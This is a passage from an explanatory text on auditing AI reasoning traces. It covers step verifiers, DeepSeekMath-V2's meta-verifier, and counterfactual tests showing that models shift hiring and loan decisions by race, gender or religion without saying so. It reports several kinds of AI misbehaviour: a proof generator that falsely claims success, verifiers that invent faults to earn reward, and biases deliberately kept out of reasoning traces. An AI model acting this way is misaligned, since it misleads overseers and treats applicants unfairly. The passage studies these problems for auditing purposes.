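A trained scorer learns to predict whatever its labels record. Jaulmes and Alam link steps that support or contradict one another into a graph, and train a network to predict from the graph whether the final answer is right. The network's accuracy was 77% on average, while a classifier that used only the length of the trace reached about 66% on the two models where they tested both. But the labels record only whether the final answer was right, so the network isn't trained to flag a trace like the example.

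### From short solutions to long traces

ProcessBench (2024) tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a maths solution, and most of its problems have a single short answer. Verifiers soon did well on it, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100. Reasoning models write much longer traces. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 of these longer traces on maths, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens each.

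Long traces have too many small steps for people to label one by one. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 therefore grouped the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, and graduates in the relevant subjects marked the faulty sections. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the models tested at finding these sections, but its average F1 score was only 40.8%. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The study used traces selected as likely to contain errors, so the share of correct flags would probably be lower in ordinary use.

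The best process reward model scored 29.2%, and a larger version of it did worse. Critics became less accurate as traces grew longer, while process reward models were less affected by length but weaker overall. Most verifiers were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a bad choice of strategy. This is a problem for auditors because Bogdan and colleagues' resampling results suggest that the choice of strategy often affects the answer more than the arithmetic does.

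These critics date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are much better. Pandit and colleagues gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They graded strictly, so a step that relied on an earlier mistake or an unjustified claim also counted as wrong. If a is the share of correct steps that a verifier accepts and b the share of wrong steps that it catches, its score is

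balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and random guessing scores about 50. When the task is to find the first error, a and b are shares of whole solutions.

| Verifier | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
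| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The Qwen model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench for finding the first error. Weak verifiers failed because they accepted nearly everything. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. An auditor who used Llama would see very few flags and might conclude that the solutions were sound.

More reasoning effort helped more than majority voting. Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts did little better than a single verdict. Pandit and colleagues also tried asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first step marked wrong, instead of asking for the first error directly. This raised Gemini's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that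 of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6, so an auditor should test both prompts on the model she plans to use.

Progress on this benchmark may have slowed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) repeated the test on individual steps with the newer GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. These models might have reached a limit on what they can verify, or the remaining disagreements might come from borderline steps that other mathematicians would label differently.

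### Where the error began

The gap between judging steps and finding the first error also appears when verifiers check agents. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested verifiers on the actions of models that use tools. The best verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and a verifier may flag those steps without finding the original mistake.

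*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that checking steps in order doesn't solve this problem. A step can look reasonable until later reasoning reveals its error. In the example, a verifier might accept the division by x and flag an error only if a later line claimed the equation had no other solutions. A developer who corrected only that line would leave the faulty division in place.

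More recent models seem good at pointing to real errors, at least when it's already clear that a trace contains one. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read traces that had led to wrong answers, marked the faulty passages and proposed a replacement for each. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a sample of 48 passages and confirmed 42 as genuine errors. It judged 33 of the 42 repairs valid. No person took part in this check, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The check also covered only the errors Astra reported, so it can't show how many Astra missed.

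To measure missed errors, researchers need traces whose errors they already know. For *ReasoningLens* (2026), GPT-5.4 inserted errors of chosen types into clean traces, a method that covers rare types well. Pandit and colleagues avoided this method because inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

### Finding what a trace leaves out

An omission has no text of its own to label, which may be why the judge in *BiasTrace* did so poorly on missing logic. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tackles the problem in maths solutions by looking at the transitions between steps. If V is true when the move from one step to the next is detailed enough and logically sound, then a "thought leap" is any place where

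V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) = false

To create examples of leaps, the researchers took structured solutions with at least six steps, left a fifth of them intact, and deleted one to three steps from each of the rest. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 588,000 of these solutions to identify where steps were missing and write them. On new solutions, 78% of the places it flagged were real deletions, and it found 78% of all deletions. A general model ten times larger, given only a prompt, scored about 34% on both measures.

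The specialised model clearly learned to recognise deletions, but deletions are not quite the same as gaps. The scoring counts it as an error if the model fails to flag a deleted line that merely repeated an earlier one, or if it flags something important that the original author left out. The researchers also wanted to improve training data rather than to audit traces. The method worked for that purpose, since filling the leaps in one large dataset raised the average maths score of a model trained on it by 5.87 percentage points.

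It is also unclear how much detail a trace needs. Step 2 of the example would satisfy most mathematicians but not a teacher who wants to see the factorisation. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) had to set a standard in its prompts, which told models not to skip computations and to rely only on theorems famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page. Its LLM judge then counted missing algebra as a fault even if the proof had outlined the method, though the same proof could be complete under a different instruction.

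*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) partly avoids this problem by asking a verifier to expand each step. The verifier has to reach the same conclusion by the same route but in more detail, and if it can't, the step may contain a gap. In the example, the verifier can easily expand step 2 into a factorisation, but it can't expand step 1 because that would need a reason why x isn't zero, and there is none. The test therefore separates harmless omissions from serious ones without a rule about how much detail is enough. A failed expansion could also mean that the verifier isn't good enough at maths, so it is a reason to look closer rather than proof of a gap.

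A method that takes less work is to search for phrases that writers use when they skip a justification. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) picks out sentences with certain sweeping phrases, then uses a judge to decide whether each one makes an important claim without a proof or citation. This method misses any gap that the writer doesn't mark with such a phrase, for example when a theorem is applied where its conditions don't hold. It would miss step 1 of the example for the same reason.

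If a reference solution exists, a model can compare the trace with it and list the missing steps. *From Proof to Program* (2025) used GPT-5 for this. But a valid solution that takes another route may lack many of the reference's steps. The paper also deleted steps from solutions that a process reward model had accepted, then scored them again with the same model. The scores averaged 0.89 with 5% of the steps removed and still 0.81 with 20% removed. This suggests that the process reward model mainly scores the steps that are present and does little to check for missing ones.

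### Verifying the verifier

A verifier can also invent faults. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to deal with this when it trained a model to write and check proofs, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs in the same way. If s is their score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earns

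R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format checks the layout of the reply and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier provided both the reward and the measurement, so some of this rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier likes.

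The third part is the proof generator. When it had to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to claim success even if the verifier could easily find flaws, much like the lenient self-graders in earlier experiments. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding honest assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta for the generator's assessment of its own proof, with the verifier's score as the standard. For a worthless proof, the generator gets 0.24 if it reports that the proof is worthless and describes the faults accurately, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. It gets 1 for a sound proof with an accurate assessment. The generator therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing faults in the proof before it finishes.

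As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot and people took longer to label its proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled the proofs itself. It analysed each proof many times, rechecked any reported faults, and marked the proof as correct if none were confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the next verifier is trained on the flawed proof as an example of correct reasoning.

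The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using a great deal of computation. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined them for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. The results are strong evidence that repeated verification can produce sound proofs, but they don't show what share of flawed proofs a single check catches. The verifier also checks the finished proof, not the trace in which the model worked it out.

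### Signs of error inside the model

A verifier that reads only text has no information about the computation that produced it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in that computation in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced part of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a substitute that imitates it using more interpretable features. For every step the model wrote, they drew an attribution graph, the kind of map that Anthropic's researchers used to find a model working backwards. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from this list whether the step was wrong.

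The experiments used true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The last row gives the best result from methods that use the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its activations.

| Training data | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
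| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| School maths | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss, but errors look different from task to task. A classifier trained on logic did worse than chance on school maths. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, so an auditor would need labelled errors from the kind of reasoning she wants to check. She would also face many false alarms, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps in school maths, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones.

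In one case, the graph helped explain an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after working out 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. Zhao and colleagues found a feature associated with multiplication that was unusually active at that step. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. A text verifier could have spotted the mistake but not identified the feature behind it.

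Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument because it takes too much computation for routine checking. They didn't compare it with a verifier that reads the steps, and they tested only a small model without reasoning training. It is therefore unknown whether the graphs would add anything to a good critic's reading of a long trace.

### Formal proof

Some steps can be checked without a learned judge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks a check that runs a step as code above a score from a process reward model. For mathematics, the strictest check is a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, which accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every inference follows from the rules. The example would fail at step 1, because the proof assistant would require a proof that x isn't zero before allowing the division.

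A formal proof cannot have gaps of this kind, but someone still has to translate the problem into a formal statement. If that statement differs from the original question, the program will certify the answer to a different question. The certificate also doesn't show how the model found the proof. The model might have derived it by reasoning, reproduced it from training data, or tried thousands of variations until one passed.

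*LogicTrack* (2026) checks individual reasoning steps with formal logic solvers and uses the results to build training examples. The examples contain a step that the solver rejected, a backtracking marker, and then a path that the solver accepted. Small models trained on them learn to write the marker and correct themselves without a solver. When such a model backtracks in use, it is imitating the checked examples, so its new step is itself unchecked.

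Formal methods are less useful for auditing decisions about people. In the warehouse case, a formal proof would have to state the missing assumption about childcare breaks, but a proof assistant would accept the assumption without checking whether it is true. The proof would also be just as valid if the applicant's surname had prompted it.

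## Testing for biases that the trace never mentions

If an applicant's surname changes a decision and the model never mentions it, an auditor can't find the bias by reading the trace. She can still change the surname, run the model again and compare the two decisions. This approach, called counterfactual input testing, works whatever the trace contains and needs no access to the model's internals.

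Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to act as a loan officer and gave it two versions of an application, identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one version and approved the other. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but in the approval it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion in either trace. An auditor who saw only one of the traces would probably have taken it for ordinary lending judgement.

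A single pair could be an accident, but over 2,500 pairs, Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

### Changing the name on a résumé

The method is older than language models. In a field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers comparable résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted the replies. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a similar test on language models. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed only the details that signal race and gender, such as names and pronouns, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate.

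Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple setting like those of earlier studies, these instructions seemed to work, with gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

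The gaps in the commercial models disappeared when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

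They also searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case where a model mentioned race or gender as a reason. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning turned on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic details reversed the decision, and again none of the traces acknowledged those details. The instructions may partly explain this omission, because a model told to ignore race may also avoid mentioning it.

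In one pair, Claude considered "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker", who had the same engineering degree and the same roughly 20 years of IT experience, largely in the military. In both traces, it noted the government background and a résumé format that could be more polished. It called Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Baker, saying his outdated format and lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier.

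### When the name is gone

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent this kind of bias. To test whether that would be enough, Karvonen and Marks replaced the demographic details with membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

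A college also signals prestige and other things, so this result alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. For better evidence, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open-weight models. From a separate set of synthetic prompts, they computed a direction u for race and another for gender, along which the average activations of the two groups differ. They also computed the midpoint b between the two groups on each direction. For any activation v, the edit is

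v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and the sum covers both directions. After the edit, every applicant sits at the midpoint on race and gender. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also shrank the effect of the colleges, even though the race direction came from prompts that never used colleges as a signal. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

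However, the edit may have changed more than race and gender. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. But if an 11-point gap closed because the less favoured half of the candidates caught up, overall acceptance would rise by only about 5.5 points.

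### Automating the search

Karvonen and Marks tested for race and gender bias because earlier research had made both obvious candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline that automatically generates candidate biases to test. For example, they ran it on Claude Sonnet 4 with 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

1. **Clustering.** Software converts each application into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into ten groups of similar applications. It picks three from each group, so that the 30 examples cover a wide range.
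2. **Proposing concepts.** OpenAI's o3 reads these examples, but not Claude's responses, and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. For each one it writes an instruction for strengthening the attribute, another for weakening or reversing it, and a guide for checking whether a trace cites it. For the loan task it produced 256 proposals, of which 65 were duplicates.
3. **Writing variations.** GPT-4.1-mini applies the two instructions to each application to produce a pair. GPT-5.2 then checks samples of the pairs for other differences that could affect the decision. This check removed 39 concepts and left 152.
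4. **Filtering ordinary traces.** GPT-5-mini reads Claude's reasoning on a sample of unmodified applications. If Claude cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of them, the pipeline drops it, because the concept is hardly hidden. This removed 68 concepts and left 84.
5. **Filtering discordant pairs.** Claude decides on both versions of each application. The pipeline looks at the pairs with opposite decisions and drops a concept if Claude cites it in more than 30% of them. This removed another 59.
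6. **Testing.** For the remaining concepts, a statistical test decides whether the decisions lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. Three concepts passed, and 22 didn't reach significance.

A concept that passes is called an unverbalized bias, though "rarely mentioned" would be more accurate. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its loan decision flipped.

### McNemar's test

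Pairs in which both versions get the same decision don't show which version the model prefers. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs. Let b be the number of pairs where the model approves only the minority-religion version, and c the number where it approves only the majority-religion version. If religion made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

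χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here is an example with invented counts that match the size of the published effect. Out of 2,500 pairs, 224 flip in favour of the minority religion and 131 flip the other way. The effect is the difference, 93, divided by 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. The statistic is 93² / 355, or about 24.4. If religion had no effect, a value this large would occur less than once in a million tests.

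The same difference would be weaker evidence if the model's answers flipped more often in both directions. With 593 flips one way and 500 the other, the effect is still 3.7 points, but the statistic is only 7.9, and chance would produce a value at least that large about once in 200 tests.

Once in 200 isn't rare enough here, because the pipeline tests many concepts. With 84 concepts and the usual cut-off of 0.05, about four would pass by luck even if none mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of concepts, which gives 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. The invented religion counts easily meet this stricter cut-off, but the erratic model's counts don't.

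### Stopping early

Running every concept on every application would be expensive, so the pipeline starts with about 200 pairs and doubles the number added at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly creates another chance of a lucky pass. The pipeline therefore uses a method from clinical trials, O'Brien–Fleming alpha spending, which sets a much stricter cut-off at the early checks:

αₛ = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √tₛ))

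In this formula, tₛ is the share of the data used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that corresponds to the corrected cut-off (about 3.43 for 0.0006). To pass, a concept needs a p-value of about 0.000001 halfway through the data, but only 0.0006 by the end. The pipeline also drops a concept if its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%.

These rules cut the cost by about a third. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 on three tasks and seven models, or roughly $97 for each bias they found. Most of the money went to generating the target models' responses to the paired inputs.

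### What the pipeline found

The three tasks were hiring, loans and university admissions. The hiring task reused the résumé data from Karvonen and Marks. The seven models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The pipeline flagged 52 unverbalized biases. This table gives the number of models affected and the effect sizes in percentage points.

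| What the models favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicants | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Minority race, ethnicity or religion | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Flawless English | none flagged | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | none flagged |
| Formal tone | none flagged | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | none flagged |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | none flagged | none flagged |

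A result of "none flagged" can include attributes that affected decisions but that the model usually mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested English proficiency in hiring, where it shifted decisions by 21.5 points. It didn't count as an unverbalized bias because the model cited it in 79% of responses.

Every flagged effect of gender favoured women, and every flagged effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. Not all of these results are independent. Claude's four gender findings in hiring, for example, come from signalling gender in different ways, such as changing a pronoun or a first name. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also tested only one kind of job, so the preference for women might not hold for others, such as nursing.

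In another case, Claude considered a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income inconsistent with his job and raised possible fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income level and approved the loan. Suspicion of the income is reasonable, and a reviewer who read only the rejection might well have praised it. Comparing the two responses shows that Claude was suspicious only when the applicant was described as Caucasian.

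### Grok's remarks about demographics

Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalized biases, none of them in admissions. It writes about demographics much more freely than the other models. GPT-4.1 cited one concept about race in 6% of ordinary admissions responses, while Grok cited it in 67.5%. In one trace, Grok described an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and wrote that this adds diversity value.

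Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model overall, but transparency only partly explains why they flagged so few concepts for it. Of the 30 concepts they flagged in other models, 27 weren't flagged for Grok, ten because Grok mentioned them and 17 because their effect didn't reach significance. The researchers also write that the racial bias in admissions operates identically in Grok and GPT-4.1, but the pipeline dropped that concept for Grok before testing any pairs, so it never measured the effect in that model.

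In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the financial assessment. Such a dismissal counts as verbalization under the paper's definition, although the paper's discussion of limits treats the same behaviour as a filter error. The definition is a serious problem for auditors because the filter could remove a case where a model wrote that ethnicity was irrelevant but ethnicity still shifted its decisions. That trace would be more misleading than one that didn't mention ethnicity at all.

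### A reasoning model and its counterpart

James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models cited planted hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for non-reasoning models. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether this advantage extends to ordinary biases by comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the loan task. Both started from the same base model, but only QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

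They found no sign of an advantage. The filter removed about 97% of the concepts that significantly affected each model's decisions (96 of 99 for QwQ and 104 of 107 for its counterpart), which left each model with three unverbalized biases. Both favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ favoured women and only its counterpart favoured formal writing.

The 97% is a crude measure. Many of the concepts that affect a loan decision are presumably ordinary, such as income, and any sensible trace would include them, so there was little room for one model to score higher. The comparison also covers only one task and one pair of models. It gives no reason to expect a reasoning model to be more open about bias, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

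### Biases planted on purpose

A detector also needs testing on biases that are known to exist. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour applicants based on each of 20 concepts, in both directions. They told the model to state the preference openly in half of the 80 cases and to keep it out of its reasoning in the other half. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), always with the right direction, and filtered out all 40 overt ones. It missed the other six because the filter wrongly judged that the model had cited the concept.

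The 85% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary biases. The instructions told the model to always approve one group and always reject the other, whereas the natural effects were between 1.5 and 6 points. The researchers also chose the 20 concepts from those the pipeline had already proposed. The experiment therefore tests whether the pipeline can confirm a strong bias after proposing the right concept, but not whether it would propose that concept in the first place.

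### Pairs that differ in more than one way

The comparison works only if the attribute is the sole relevant difference between the two versions, which is hard to arrange. To test whether models prefer longer résumés, GPT-4.1-mini cut each job description to a single sentence, but this also removed achievements that an employer would want to know about. The quality check rejected this concept. It rejected 42% of all the concepts it examined and 65% of those for hiring, since almost any change to a résumé changes the candidate's apparent qualifications.

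Some confounded pairs still got through. In the paper's example of a preference for formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a holiday for his family. Gemma 3 27B might have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone. In the example for Spanish, the edited résumé adds experience translating documents as well as fluency.

One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and these ratings were within one point of GPT-5.2's in 80% of cases. A pair needs at least a 4 on the five-point scale to be acceptable, so a one-point difference can decide whether it is usable. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the pairs behind any finding before acting on it.

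Even a clean edit can have more than one meaning. Fluent Spanish is a skill, but it may also suggest an applicant's ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate the two by also testing French, German and Mandarin. Spanish had the largest effect in three of four models, at 3.5 to 4.5 points, while French and German had little effect. This hints that ethnicity matters, but the test used only 200 pairs per language, and none of the effects passed the full pipeline. The test also left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the pipeline had flagged the Spanish effect.

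### Concepts that nobody proposes

The pipeline can't find a bias that o3 doesn't think of. The prompt asks o3 what a malicious or biased person might pick up from an application, and recommends looking at protected attributes, the legal term for characteristics such as race and sex. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rediscovery of race and gender bias as support for their method. It shows that the tests work, but it is weaker evidence that the pipeline can find unexpected biases, because the prompt pointed o3 towards those attributes. The biases involving flawless English and formal tone are better evidence of that.

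An auditor can add her own concepts to the list, which is sensible when she knows the field. A mortgage specialist might suspect certain postcodes, for example. But every extra concept makes the Bonferroni cut-off stricter. In one run with 281 concepts, Gemma-2-9B approved women 2.2 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 0.003. That would be significant in a study of gender alone, but it was well above the corrected cut-off of 0.00018.

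Proxies cause a different problem, because the filter checks for the concept itself and doesn't catch substitutes, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. A model might cite an applicant's career break as the reason for rejecting her when it was actually responding to her sex, or praise community work that it associates with a particular group. The bias may then count as unverbalized even though a well-informed reader could have seen a sign of it in the text.

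### Flips that would have happened anyway

Moving the 30% threshold, which seems generous, would change little. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models cited most concepts in discordant pairs either often or hardly at all, with only 8.2% of concepts cited at rates between 20% and 40%. The accuracy of the judge that applies the threshold is a bigger concern. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 84% of 100 test cases, with a kappa of 0.67, and it more often marked a citation where people hadn't than missed one they had marked.

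A larger problem is that the rate includes accidental flips. Each model gave only one response per version, sampled with some randomness, so the decisions in some pairs would have differed even if the two versions had been identical. In the invented loan example, suppose that all 131 flips towards the majority religion were accidents. About 131 of the 224 flips in the other direction would then be accidents too, and the sentence on religion would have caused only 93. Suppose also that the model cited religion in all 93 of those pairs and no others. It would have disclosed the bias every time the bias changed a decision, but the rate would be only 93 / 355, or 26%, and the filter would still label the bias unverbalized.

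This is an extreme case, and many of the published rates are so low that chance changes in the decision can't explain them. Claude cited the applicant's ethnicity in only 1.7% of responses for its largest loan effect. But for rates above about 10%, an auditor should run each version several times and check the traces for applications where the decision changes consistently. Answers also switch by chance in the planted-hint test, and researchers who use it usually correct for this.

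### How certain the effects are

Arcuschin and colleagues report that 35 of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The other 17 intervals include zero, which looks odd for effects that passed such a strict test.

The type of interval probably explains this. The researchers used the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two separate groups of people and ignores that each application appears in both versions. Much of the variation between applications cancels out within pairs, so these intervals are too wide. For the effect of religion on Claude's loans, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a standard paired interval computed from the invented counts would run from about 2.2 to 5.2. An interval that includes zero is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss a finding.

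The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction. The researchers describe them as lower bounds because the pipeline discards borderline cases, but a strict significance cut-off also favours estimates that came out high by chance. With 1,600 pairs, a cut-off of 0.001 and a fifth of the pairs flipping, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 4.6 points. Many of the reported effects are smaller than that, so some probably passed partly by luck and would shrink if measured again.

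The same lack of sensitivity makes the pipeline miss real effects. In a separate check on hiring, the researchers rewrote the variations for nine concepts three times and ran each version on Gemma 3 12B. The four concepts the pipeline had flagged in earlier runs shifted decisions by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The five it hadn't flagged, including willingness to relocate, shifted them by 0.9 to 3.1 points. No effect changed direction between the three sets. The pipeline's list is therefore better evidence that the listed biases exist than that unlisted ones don't.

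### Repeating the tests elsewhere

The findings held up fairly well when Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. A gender bias appeared in all five runs, biases related to flawless English and formal tone in four, and a bias related to minority ethnicity in two. No run contradicted another. Their hiring results also agree in direction with those of Karvonen and Marks, though the effects were smaller. This is a partial replication because both teams used the same résumés. An online demo, *Unverbalized Biases in LLMs*, lets visitors rerun six of the tests. According to the demo, QwQ never mentioned Spanish in its reasoning, but the paper gives a rate of 11.8%.

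*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found bias in the opposite direction in mortgage decisions. The researchers gave several generations of models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race, either by stating it or through names and locations. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones, and the disparity was larger for riskier loans. Simple changes to the prompt reduced it, while Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions failed once the setting became realistic. The studies differ in their models, prompts and data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. An auditor can't assume that a bias found in one system will have the same direction in another, or that the same remedy will work.

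The mortgage study also measured interest rates, which shows that the method isn't limited to yes-or-no decisions. Two applicants might both get a loan but at different rates, and a test that counted only approvals would miss this. McNemar's test doesn't apply to interest rates, but an experimenter can subtract one rate from the other in each pair and test whether the average difference is zero. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest treating open-ended answers in a similar way, with a judge that scores the quality or toxicity of each response, though they didn't try it. The judge would need its own test for bias, because it might score the same text differently if a name in it changed.

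Changing the input can also expose influences unrelated to people's characteristics. The river questions described earlier do this, as do the reversed comparisons in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. When two answers to these questions contradict each other, one must logically be wrong, but no such rule determines which of two loan decisions was right.

### Unmentioned and unfair

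Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the pipeline to decide whether a bias is unfair. One of their results shows that a bias needn't be unfair. In the run on Gemma-2-9B, the only effect they reported as significant was a preference for applicants who wanted to borrow less relative to their income. At 3.7 points, it was as large as the effect of religion on Claude. A lender has good reason to consider that ratio, so the problem, if there is one, is that the trace doesn't mention it.

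Other cases need more judgement. Grammatical mistakes in a loan application are weak evidence of whether the applicant will repay, and penalising them could disadvantage immigrants. The same mistakes would be relevant in an application for an editing job. Knowing Spanish might help an IT worker whose colleagues or customers speak it, even if the job description doesn't ask for it.

A factor can also be unfair when the model states it openly. Grok counted an admissions applicant's presumed ethnicity in her favour, although the prompt hadn't asked it to consider diversity. The pipeline filters out such concepts because a reader could find them in the trace, so an auditor who wants a full list of biases also has to look at what was filtered out.

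## Measuring what trace audits catch and miss

An auditor who reads 1,000 traces and finds no sign of bias has learned little unless she knows how often she would notice a bias that was there. To measure this, researchers test auditors on cases where they can determine whether a flaw is present without relying on the trace. Many of the studies described so far did this for one kind of flaw, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, assembled 13 evaluations at OpenAI that cover bias, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), cheating and ordinary problem-solving.

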